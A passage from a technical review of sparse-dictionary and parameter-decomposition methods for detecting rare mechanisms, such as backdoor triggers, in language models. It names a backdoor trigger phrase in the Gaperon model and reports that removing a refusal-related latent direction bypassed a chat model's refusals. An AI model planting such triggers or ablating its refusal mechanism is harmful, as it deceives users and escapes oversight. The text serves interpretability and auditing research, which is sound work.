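Here $P(w)$ is the original network's probability for word $w$, and $Q(w)$ is its probability after the change. The divergence is zero if the output stays the same, and for small changes it grows with the square of the change. Omitting A gives a divergence of 0.0000125 nats, and omitting B gives 0.12, about 10,000 times as much. Squared error gives no reason to use a dictionary's one spare latent for B rather than A. Under KL divergence, representing B would reduce the average loss more than representing A, even if B fired a thousand times less often.

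Real networks show similar differences. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that the size of a random vector added to a model's activations only weakly predicted its effect on the loss. Vectors of equal size could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on their direction. Multiplying the vector by the gradient predicted the effect better, especially for small changes and in later layers.

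A dictionary trained on squared error can also use latents on directions that barely affect the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, give an example from GPT-2. They took the direction along which activations before layer 10 vary most and replaced its values with those from other text at every position but the first. The output changed by only 0.01 nats, less than for any of the next 29 directions. Their squared-error dictionary reproduced this direction faithfully and had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from it. A dictionary trained on the output had two latents in the same region.

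### Training on the output

Braun and colleagues' method, end-to-end training, puts the dictionary's reconstruction back into the network and compares the outputs. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\,\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $y$ is the network's normal output distribution, $\hat y$ is its output when it runs on the reconstruction, and $\phi$ is the strength of the sparsity penalty. Only the dictionary learns, while the network's weights stay fixed.

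One risk is that the reconstruction could produce the right output through computations that the network does not normally use. A second version of the loss therefore adds the squared error at every later layer:

$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\rVert_2^2$$

where $l$ is the dictionary's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the dictionary.

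The team trained dictionaries of 46,080 latents on about 400 million tokens of GPT-2's activations. The table compares three of these dictionaries that raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

| Training loss | Active latents per token | Alive latents | Increase in model's loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

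With the same number of active latents, each end-to-end version raised the model's loss by less than 45 per cent of the amount that the squared-error version did. Doubling the squared-error version's data or enlarging its dictionary made no noticeable difference.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The version trained only on KL divergence also learned quite different latents from one random seed to another, which makes it harder to check a rare latent by looking for it in a second run. Adding the later layers to the loss fixed this.

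### A short fine-tune

Most of this benefit is available more cheaply. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained dictionaries on squared error and switched to a mixed loss for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

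The method recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch so that the two terms have equal size, and treats $\alpha$ as a constant when computing gradients.

With the number of active latents fixed, the fine-tune removed 20 to 50 per cent of the increase in the model's loss. On Gemma-2-2B, it took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20.

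However, the fine-tune probably does little for rare features. A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens has a 78 per cent chance of not appearing in 25 million. Karvonen also found that a very small, rank-two update to the dictionary's weights gave more than half of the improvement. This suggests that much of the gain comes from fixing a simple error shared by many tokens rather than from learning new features.

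The rule for $\alpha$ makes matters worse. If a rare mechanism appears in a batch and the dictionary represents it poorly, the batch's KL divergence rises and $\alpha$ falls, so a batch with ten times the usual divergence gets a tenth of the usual weight. A fixed $\alpha$ is better for using this method to look for rare mechanisms.

### Choosing latents by their gradients

Olmo and colleagues kept squared error as the loss but changed which latents a TopK dictionary may use. Their method selects the $k$ latents with the largest values of

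$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\,\big|d_i\cdot\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{model}}(x)\big|$$

where $d_i$ is latent $i$'s decoder direction and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the language model's own loss. The second term estimates how much that loss would change if the latent were off. A small latent can therefore displace a larger one if it points in a direction to which the output is sensitive. Because only selected latents receive training updates, the dictionary gradually learns more directions of this kind.

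The team tested the method on GPT-2 with about 14 million training tokens. At a given number of active latents, the new dictionaries raised the model's loss slightly less than ordinary TopK ones did. With 32 active latents, 34 per cent of the new dictionaries' latents were dead, compared with 43 per cent for TopK. On average, adding a latent's direction to the activations raised the probability of its associated words more than five times as much with the new dictionaries as with the TopK ones.

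The method needs the gradient for every token, so even using a finished dictionary requires running the language model partly forwards and backwards. The team saw no significant increase in compute on GPT-2. A more basic limitation is that a gradient describes only the effects of small changes.

Suppose a backdoor's trigger feature raises the log-odds of the correct French word from −10 to 10. With the feature present, the model is almost certain of the word, so the gradient of its loss is tiny. Based on that gradient, removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.0009 nats, but the true increase is 10 nats. Gradient estimates can therefore be least accurate for the mechanisms that control the output most completely. Removing each latent in turn and rerunning the model would avoid this error but take far more computation.

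### Why frequency still matters

These methods change how much a feature counts on each firing, but they still average over tokens. The earlier cost formula therefore still applies, with the loss added on each firing, $\Delta\ell$, in place of $a^2$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = p\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta\ell \mid \text{the feature fires}]$$

Replacing squared error with KL divergence changes the expectation but keeps $p$. Braun and colleagues define a functionally important feature as one that helps explain the network's behaviour on the training distribution. By that definition, a mechanism that almost never fires is unimportant, even if it is decisive when it does.

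Suppose a trigger feature fires once in 100 million tokens, and omitting it raises the loss by 10 nats each time, which makes the correct token about 22,000 times less likely. Averaged over all tokens, the loss rises by $10^{-7}$ nats. The dictionaries in the table above raised the average loss by more than a million times as much.

Squared error would give the feature even less weight. In the earlier worked example, missing a feature this rare adds an error 700 million times smaller than the error that Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries could leave. Comparing roughly across different models, training on the output makes the feature's share of the total error about 500 times larger. That could be enough for the dictionary to learn a latent for it, but a feature 500 times rarer would have only about the share this one had before. Training on the output also doesn't change how many examples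 contain the feature.

To remove the factor of $p$, the loss has to give different inputs different weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = \mathbb{E}[w(x)\,\ell(x)]$$

If the loss weight $w$ is 1 on ordinary tokens and $1/p$ on tokens where the mechanism fires, the increase in loss from omitting the mechanism no longer depends on its firing frequency $p$. But nobody knows where an undiscovered mechanism fires, so a researcher can't set these weights. They can instead choose text in which the mechanism is likely to be more common, or use a tilted loss, which gives extra weight to inputs with large errors.

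### How averages hide failures

The same problem affects evaluation. A common score is the fraction of loss recovered:

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{0} - \mathcal{L}_{\hat x}}{\mathcal{L}_{0} - \mathcal{L}_{x}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_x$ is the model's normal loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\hat x}$ is its loss when it runs on the reconstruction, and $\mathcal{L}_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. Zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss.

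They preferred a measure based on pretraining compute. A language model's loss falls fairly predictably with more training compute, so one can estimate how much compute it would take to train a comparable model whose loss is as high as GPT-4's with the dictionary inserted. The pretraining compute recovered is that amount as a fraction of GPT-4's own training compute. For this dictionary it was only 10 per cent.

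The two scores differ so much because a large cut in training compute raises the loss only slightly. Suppose the part of the loss that training can reduce is 1 nat for the full model and is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only about 0.12 nats higher.

Pretraining compute recovered is a stricter score, but it is still based on average loss. Under the same assumptions, a dictionary that was perfect except for missing the trigger feature would recover 99.9998 per cent of the compute.

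Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* how early average performance can level off. They trained dictionaries on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and inserted them into the model. Dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well than those trained on 500 million, and those trained on 25 or 50 million came very close. But in one set of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of latents after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million, strictly matched latents in the 500-million-token version. Stopping when the average levelled off would therefore have left very different latents from those found with the full 500 million tokens.

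An average over ordinary text can also improve while a particular ability gets worse. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) added a loss term that preserves what simple linear models can predict from the activations. Across three pairs of GPT-2 dictionaries, this reduced the average KL divergence on web text by 1 to 2.6 per cent. But on a test where the model must work out which of two people receives something, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary dictionaries.

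Evaluations should therefore report the divergence on the worst inputs as well as the mean. For example, two dictionaries might be tested on 10 million tokens. Dictionary A causes a divergence of 0.1 nats on every token. Dictionary B does very slightly better on almost every token but misses a mechanism that fires on one token in a million, where the divergence is 10 nats. Dictionary B can still have the lower mean.

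| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean divergence | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.1 | 0.09999 |
| Mean of the worst 10 tokens | 0.1 | 10 |

The means are equal, and B looks marginally better at the 99.9th percentile. The failure is visible only in the worst ten tokens. A percentile can show the failure only if the fraction of tokens above it is smaller than the fraction on which the mechanism fires.

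Research on circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers propose as explanations of how it does a task, has already measured worst cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared each of three circuits with the full model on a million pairs of inputs, and reported the maximum and high percentiles of the divergence between their outputs. Each circuit's maximum divergence was far above its mean.

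Real dictionaries make many large errors for ordinary reasons, so a missed mechanism won't stand out as clearly as it does in the table. It helps to save the worst few thousand inputs and look for groups that share something, such as a phrase or a file format. It also helps to state how many tokens the test used, because a sample in which a mechanism never fires can't show how well the dictionary handles it.

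### Whether good reconstruction predicts usefulness

Among similar dictionaries, reconstruction error predicts average fidelity well. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents fixed, squared error and KL divergence followed a clean power law as dictionaries grew. Reconstruction error is a much worse predictor of whether a dictionary contains what a researcher needs.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the best-known negative results in 2025. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples to identify harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). They tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

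A linear probe (a simple classifier) on the original activations was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. No single latent could fit even the training examples, and a set of about 20 that could fit them did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. A linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions also did significantly worse there than the first probe, which suggests that the dictionary had discarded relevant information.

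Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap, so unsuitable training data seems to explain only part of the failure. The model may also have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the probe could be combining many other features. The team made dictionary research a lower priority and advised those who continue it to spend less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity. They did find dictionaries fairly helpful for spotting accidental patterns in their datasets.

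*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a wider study, also found that simple methods without dictionaries could achieve similar results. In a related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

In some tests, dictionaries that reconstruct better are less useful. In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for dictionaries, Matryoshka dictionaries separated concepts much better than other types did, despite slightly worse reconstruction. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested whether latents in TopK dictionaries still fire when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Many did not, especially those for rare features, and this reliability could fall as reconstruction improved. A latent for a rare mechanism could therefore fire on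 one phrasing of the trigger and miss another.

The tests of usefulness also have problems. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 when a few latents had to identify a concept, while fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90 and 0.72. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the tests in *SAEBench*. Two of them switch off latents linked to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. A dictionary's scores on these two tests could fall the longer it trained, and Chanin advises against using either.

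Karvonen relied partly on these two tests to judge the short fine-tune. Without them, the evidence is mixed. The fine-tune made ReLU dictionaries better at identifying concepts and at changing one fact without disturbing others, but it made TopK dictionaries slightly worse at changing one fact without disturbing others. The fine-tune clearly improves average fidelity, but there is no good evidence that it makes dictionaries more useful in general.

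Even when a dictionary has a latent that seems to match a mechanism, the text that activates the latent may not show what it does. In a preliminary research note from May 2026, Anthropic describes two latents that both fire on the word "green" and directly favour similar output words. When the team asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

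The two latents had different effects because they connect to different later features. The one that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours, while the other connects mostly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the team asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents by how likely they were to have that effect. A score of 0 means the right latent always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw only the texts on which each latent fired most strongly. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the output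 words that each latent favours brought it to 0.355.

This is weak evidence for the method because it covers only ten groups. The connections also come partly from statistics on which latents fire together, and these would be hard to estimate for a very rare latent. But the hex example shows how an auditor could dismiss a latent that matters. Suppressing that latent did not change the answer about grass, and it affected the output only when the prompt asked for a colour code.

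## Choosing training data in which the rare mechanism fires more often

A loss that averages over tokens still contains the factor $p$, but researchers can raise $p$ by training the dictionary on text in which the feature is more common.

### What enrichment saves

Suppose a feature fires only in text on one topic, and that topic makes up a fraction $s$ of general text. If a researcher raises the topic's share of the dictionary's training data to $q$, the feature's frequency rises from $p$ to

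$$p' = \frac{q}{s}\,p$$

The frequency of features that never occur in the topic falls to about $1-q$ of what it was.

Suppose a feature fires once in a billion tokens of general text, on a topic that makes up one token in 100,000. Raising the topic's share to 1 per cent makes the feature a thousand times more common, so it fires once in a million tokens. The data needed for 200 firings falls from 200 billion tokens to 200 million. By the earlier rule of thumb, the number of latents needed falls from a billion to a million, and the training compute from about $10^{25}$ operations to $10^{19}$. Features outside the topic become only 1 per cent rarer. Raising the topic's share to 90 per cent would make the feature another 90 times more common, but features outside the topic would become ten times rarer.

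A thousandfold reduction in the number of latents needed is the best case. The topic's other features also become more common and compete for the same latents, especially if some are continuous features of the kind Michaud and colleagues studied.

Enrichment doesn't create examples, so in this case 200 firings still require 2 million tokens on the topic, the amount found in 200 billion tokens of general text. It helps because searching that text takes less compute than running the network and training a dictionary on all of it. Repeating a few passages many times would produce more firings, but the surrounding text would be the same each time, and the dictionary could learn that text instead of the mechanism. Targeted parameter decomposition applies enrichment to weights.

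### Oversampling a topic

Anthropic described the simplest method in an informal note in September 2024. The team wanted latents specific to biological weapons but found few in their 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, so they generated synthetic text about bioweapons and mixed it into the dictionary's training data.

Before the change, the most relevant latents were about resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs. Afterwards, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts fired on text about modifying pathogens, and another important one fired on text about dispersing viral particles. These are a few chosen examples, without a count of the new latents the dictionary gained.

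In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues soon used such dictionaries to separate harmful from harmless biology prompts, training simple models on the latents that fired on each prompt. Oversampling biology text in the dictionary's training data improved the results on every test set except the human-written one. On synthetic prompts translated into other languages and encodings, a classifier using a dictionary trained on 90 per cent biology text scored 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one using the raw activations, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The results on human-written prompts did not improve, so some of the benefit elsewhere may have come from test prompts that resembled the synthetic training text.

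### When the missing feature is common in use

A feature is sometimes rare in a dictionary's training text just because that text differs from what the network handles in use. For example, the dictionary trained on the Pile in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* represented the refusal direction poorly.

Kissane and colleagues calculated the direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions by subtracting the average activation on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones. They then looked for the latent closest to it in each dictionary. The Pile dictionary's latent fired on mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb". The chat dictionary's latent fired mostly at the end of a harmful request, just before the model would refuse.

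The team also removed each latent's direction from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction bypassed refusals more effectively than removing the Pile latent's, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

Reconstruction scores gave some indication of the problem, but only when measured on relevant text. On conversations, the Pile dictionary explained 75 per cent of the variance and the chat dictionary 81 per cent.

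The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. A dictionary trained on conversations, using activations from the base model (the version before chat training), reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile dictionary did. Even 100 million tokens of user instructions, without any replies, gave a better reconstruction than 400 million tokens of the Pile. An analyst could get this improvement by training on the kind of text the model sees in use, without suspecting anything about refusal.

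Working with a larger chat model, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning an existing dictionary on conversations worked about as well as training a new one, and they recommend fine-tuning because it is easier. They also expanded the dictionary's training data with the prompts used to train their detectors for harmful requests, in some runs including several copies of each. This did not significantly change how well the detectors worked, although the results were noisy enough to hide a small benefit.

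### Confining a dictionary to one domain

A researcher who cares about only one domain can train only on text from that domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The dictionaries had between 16,000 and a million latents.

The domain-specific dictionaries explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries with the same number of active latents. They had latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur. The Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison included several for common words, such as "often" and forms of "get".

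O'Neill and colleagues also tested how well a linear map could predict each dictionary's errors from the original activations. They took predictable errors as a sign that the dictionary had missed features. The map predicted less of the error in the medical dictionaries than in the others. They concluded that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires.

That conclusion goes too far. Variance explained and the linear test are both averages, so a feature that fires once in a million medical tokens has almost no effect on either. It would also fire only about 49 times in the 49 million tokens used for training. About 94 per cent of the questions came from a single collection of medical entrance exams, which may not activate features that matter in, say, hospital notes.

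### Finding more text from a few examples

Someone with only a handful of examples can use them to search for more. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, call the result a specialised sparse autoencoder. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Collect a small set of seed examples of the topic.
2. Search a large general corpus for similar text.
3. Fine-tune an existing general dictionary on what the search returns.

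One experiment used 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a seed to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text. Searching by meaning, with a model that turns texts into vectors, worked better than searching by keyword, which did particularly badly on physics text in a different format from the seed. Reordering the search results by how closely their effect on the dictionary's gradients matched the seed's helped only slightly. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the other format, probably because the dictionary learned the papers' template.

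To test how well each dictionary covered rare concepts, the team counted how many rare physics tokens were among the ten output tokens that at least one latent promoted most. The specialised dictionary covered more of these tokens than one fine-tuned on unselected web text. This evidence is indirect, because a latent can promote a word in the output without detecting the concept in the input.

A second test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on only male professors and female nurses. The team removed latents associated with gender and measured accuracy on each combination of job and gender. The lowest of the four accuracies was 76.0 per cent with a general dictionary and 88.5 per cent with a dictionary specialised using five seed biographies and 8 million retrieved tokens. But after the team retrained the classifier, these figures rose to 89.0 and 89.5 per cent, respectively.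 Gender is also common in biographies, so the test is better evidence that domain text is useful than that the method finds rare features.

### The tilted loss

Even within a topic, an ordinary loss gives most weight to common features. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. If a batch has $n$ examples with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, the tilted loss is

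$$\tilde{\mathcal L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t\,\ell_i}\right)$$

where $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. Example $i$ contributes to the gradient with weight $e^{t\ell_i}/\sum_j e^{t\ell_j}$. The table shows the effect on a batch of three examples with losses of 1, 2 and 3.

| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Weight on loss 1 | Weight on loss 2 | Weight on loss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
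| Close to 0 | 2.00 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 2.31 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 10 | 2.89 | Almost 0 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

With no tilt, the result is the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch.

The team trained a dictionary of 64 latents on a tiny model of children's stories, using a tilt of a billion, which in effect trains on only the worst example in each batch. The dictionary reconstructed rare tokens better than an ordinary one did, and its worst error was smaller, but its average error was slightly larger. On physics text, adding a tilt to the retrieval method covered more rare tokens than retrieval alone. The latents also fired more broadly, so they were better for detecting a concept than for controlling it precisely.

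The tilt helps only if missing the feature gives a token one of the largest errors in its batch. Suppose a dictionary leaves 35 per cent of a typical vector's squared length unexplained. If it misses a feature that makes up 5 per cent of the squared length, the error on that feature's tokens rises to about 38 per cent. Many ordinary tokens will have larger errors than that, and a strong tilt would train on them instead. The tilt also does nothing for a feature in batches where the feature never fires, so it can't replace the search for text that makes the feature fire.

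### Training a second dictionary on the first one's errors

Fine-tuning may leave the dictionary's latents almost unchanged. *Domain-specific SAEs* (Drori, 2024) compared three ways of adapting a dictionary to textbooks on subjects such as biology and physics, using 1 to 10 million tokens for each. The three methods were fine-tuning a general dictionary, training a small new one directly on the textbooks, and training a small one on whatever the general dictionary failed to reconstruct.

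The first two preserved the model's predictions slightly better. But the fine-tuned latents, especially their encoder directions, were so close to the originals that they fired on the same text and had the same interpretations. The latents trained on errors fired less often on web text and were less like existing ones. In a blind comparison, human raters judged them more specific to the subject than latents trained directly on the textbooks. Drori tested only one model, so these differences may not hold for others.

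Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, developed the third approach into a method called SAE Boost. It freezes the first dictionary and calculates its error on each vector of domain text:

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

A second dictionary then learns to reconstruct $e$, and its output is added to $\hat{x}$. The second decoder has no offset, so its output is zero when none of its latents fire.

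Training a second dictionary on the first one's reconstruction error reduces competition from common features, because the first dictionary has already accounted for much of what they contribute. If the first dictionary leaves 35 per cent of a vector unexplained, a feature that it missed completely and that makes up 5 per cent of the vector is a seventh of the error. The feature still fires just as rarely, so the second dictionary also needs training text enriched with examples of it.

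Koriagin and colleagues trained second dictionaries with 1,024 latents on a billion tokens each of chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates. The table shows their results for the debates with a dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Method | Variance explained, debates | Variance explained, general text | Active latents per token, general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 69.3% | 71.9% | 50 |
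| Second dictionary trained on errors | 77.4% | 71.9% | 50 |
| New latents added to the original | 77.4% | 71.6% | 52 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.0% | 51.5% | 81 |

Full fine-tuning did best on the debates but lost much of its accuracy on general text. Adding latents to the original dictionary worked nearly as well as SAE Boost. On chemistry and Russian, it explained slightly more variance than SAE Boost but had more active latents.

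A second dictionary trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31 per cent, and the harm became negligible only after about 200 million tokens. Many rare topics don't have that much text. An analyst with less can still study the second dictionary's latents on the topic, but should check for this damage before using the dictionary on general text.

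The error contains more than missing features. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear map could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation. The unpredictable part seemed to contain fewer missing features, and dictionaries trained on it were worse. The error can also contain traces of features the first dictionary already has. Bricken and colleagues found that a classifier using only the errors did about as well on biology prompts as one using the latents. They suggested that this was because the L1 penalty shrinks latents, which leaves part of each feature in the error. It is therefore worth comparing each new latent's direction with those in the first dictionary before concluding that it represents a new feature.

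### The need for a suspected topic

All of these methods except matching the text to the model's ordinary use require the analyst to suspect a topic or have an example. This requirement is easy to meet for known dangers, because a team could list subjects such as bioweapons and computer intrusion and include more training data about each.

A list like this helps little against an arbitrary trigger. An auditor who suspected that Gaperon switched languages could collect text that mixes English and French, but the trigger phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" would be no more common in that text. Antoun and colleagues could train some of their dictionaries on extra text containing the trigger because they already knew the phrase.

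One alternative is to select varied activations without choosing a topic. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already picked. Random selection gave better reconstruction. Farthest-point sampling gave latents that a language model could describe more accurately in 79 per cent of comparisons, but it also tended to pick unusually long activation vectors.

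The method was not tested on known rare features. It would probably miss many of them, since a feature that makes up 5 per cent of a vector's squared length hardly changes that vector's distance from others. The method also has to run the network on all the text before it can choose training data, so it saves less computation than searching the text directly.

### Latents that track the enriched text

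Enriched text usually differs from ordinary text in more than its topic. It may come from one source, follow one template or have the style of the model that wrote it. Enrichment also makes features of that source, template or style more common, and a dictionary may learn those features instead of the mechanism.

In Bricken and colleagues' biology classifiers, one important latent fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as requests for 2,000 words with headers in italics. Most prompts with these instructions in the synthetic data were harmless, so the classifier treated the latent as evidence of harmlessness. The team made three new versions of each of 300 harmful prompts, each with an added formatting request, and the classifier rated almost all 900 harmless. A classifier trained on raw activations made the same mistake. Smith and colleagues had a similar problem: one of their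 best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions.

A latent that works on the enriched text may also fail elsewhere. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined latents for whether a model can answer a question, and found that they transferred inconsistently to other kinds of text. Four control sets can help to separate a latent for the mechanism from one for the text around it:

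| Control text | What a misleading latent would do |
|---|---|
| Same source and format, without the mechanism | Fire anyway, because it tracks style or format |
| Same mechanism, in human-written or translated text | Stay off, because it depends on particular wording |
| Same behaviour with an ordinary cause | Fire anyway, because it tracks the behaviour |
| A large sample of ordinary text | Fire by mistake on unrelated tokens |

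For the third control, Antoun and colleagues used ordinary translation requests, which also make the model write in another language. Passing all four tests shows that a latent detects the mechanism, but not that changing the latent would change the behaviour.

The sample of ordinary text has to be large because a latent that rarely fires by mistake can still do so far more often than a rare mechanism fires. Suppose the mechanism fires once in 100 million tokens and the latent fires by mistake once in a million. The latent would look perfect on a small test set where half the prompts contain the mechanism, but about 99 per cent of its firings on ordinary text would be mistakes. A sample needs about 3 million ordinary tokens to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one of these mistakes.

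Random initialization can also make enrichment look more effective than it was, because two dictionaries trained on the same data can differ in many of their latents. A latent that appears in one enriched dictionary but not in one ordinary dictionary may therefore have nothing to do with the added text. A fair comparison needs several dictionaries of each kind, trained from different random initializations.

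### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on what text is available and whether the dictionary must still work on general text.

- **The behaviour is common in use.** Fine-tune an existing dictionary on real conversations or other text from the model's normal use. If the latents hardly change, train a new dictionary on that text.
- **You are training a large dictionary anyway and have a list of topics.** Mix in text on each topic. A share of about 1 per cent each can make a rare topic far more common at little cost to everything else.
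- **You have a good general dictionary and at least 200 million tokens on the topic.** Train a second dictionary on the first one's errors.
- **You have only a few examples.** Search a large corpus by meaning, then train on the results without repeating the seed. A tilted loss is worth trying if finding rare concepts matters more than precise control.
- **You care about only one domain.** Train a dictionary on that domain alone, using text from several sources.
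- **You have no suspected topic or example.** Enrichment is unlikely to find the mechanism, so spend the effort on methods that search for unknown triggers or examine the weights directly.

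## Rare mechanisms when the weights are decomposed

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular topic can't enrich the training data with it, but still has the network's weights. Unlike a dictionary, a parameter decomposition can't leave a mechanism out entirely, because its parts add up to those weights, but it can fail to separate the mechanism from everything else.

### Subcomponents and causal importance

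Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying activation vectors by weight matrices. Parameter decomposition writes each matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent $u_c v_c^\top$ takes the dot product of the incoming vector with $v_c$ and adds $u_c$, scaled by the result, to the output. The remainder of the weight matrix is $\Delta$.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows superposition. The readout matrix in the earlier three-feature example splits into three subcomponents, one for each feature. On the vector (2, 0), they output 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the first subcomponent affects the result for this input.

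The causal importance of a subcomponent, $g_c(x)$, expresses this need as a number between 0 and 1 for each token. At 0, it should be possible to remove (or "ablate") the subcomponent wholly or partly without changing the network's output. At 1, the subcomponent has to stay. Training tests this by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

The mask can take any value from $g_c$ to 1, so it is always 1 when $g_c$ is 1. Ideally, the output would stay the same whatever the values of $r_c$. Measuring importance directly would take far too many runs, so a second neural network learns to predict it.

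The unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination, because removing them all at once is too lenient a test. For example, two subcomponents could cancel each other out, so that removing both has no effect but removing one changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a fake decomposition that has one made-up component for every training text, built to give the right output on that text alone. This decomposition explains nothing about the network, yet it passes the test when all the other components are removed. It would fail if some of them were left partly on.

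### From APD to VPD

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* with a method named Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). In their example, a network has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons and layers, but together they form one component, and removing it shouldn't affect inputs that don't involve the fact.

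APD looks for simple components that sum to the original weights and reproduce the network's behaviour on its training distribution with as few components active at a time as possible. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate which components matter most and keeps a fixed number of them. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the team applied the method only to toy models, often after extensive tuning.

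Later that year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which splits the weights into much smaller parts, called rank-one subcomponents. It also replaces the gradient estimates with learned importances and random masks. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of the APD toy models and in two harder models where APD failed.

The 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), was the first to decompose a full language model. Random masks can miss the most damaging combinations, so VPD also uses gradient ascent to find masks that change the output as much as possible. Its loss has five terms:

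| Term | Coefficient | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | KL divergence from the original output under the most damaging masks found |
| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | KL divergence from the original output under random masks |
| Importance | 0.0002 | $s_c$, summed over subcomponents |
| Frequency | 0.0001 | $s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$, summed over subcomponents |
| Remainder | 10 million | The average squared entry of $\Delta$ |

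$s_c$ is the sum of subcomponent $c$'s importances over the tokens in the batch, each raised to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. If every importance is 0 or 1, $s_c$ is the number of tokens for which $c$ is important. The importance and frequency terms are then divided by the number of tokens in the batch.

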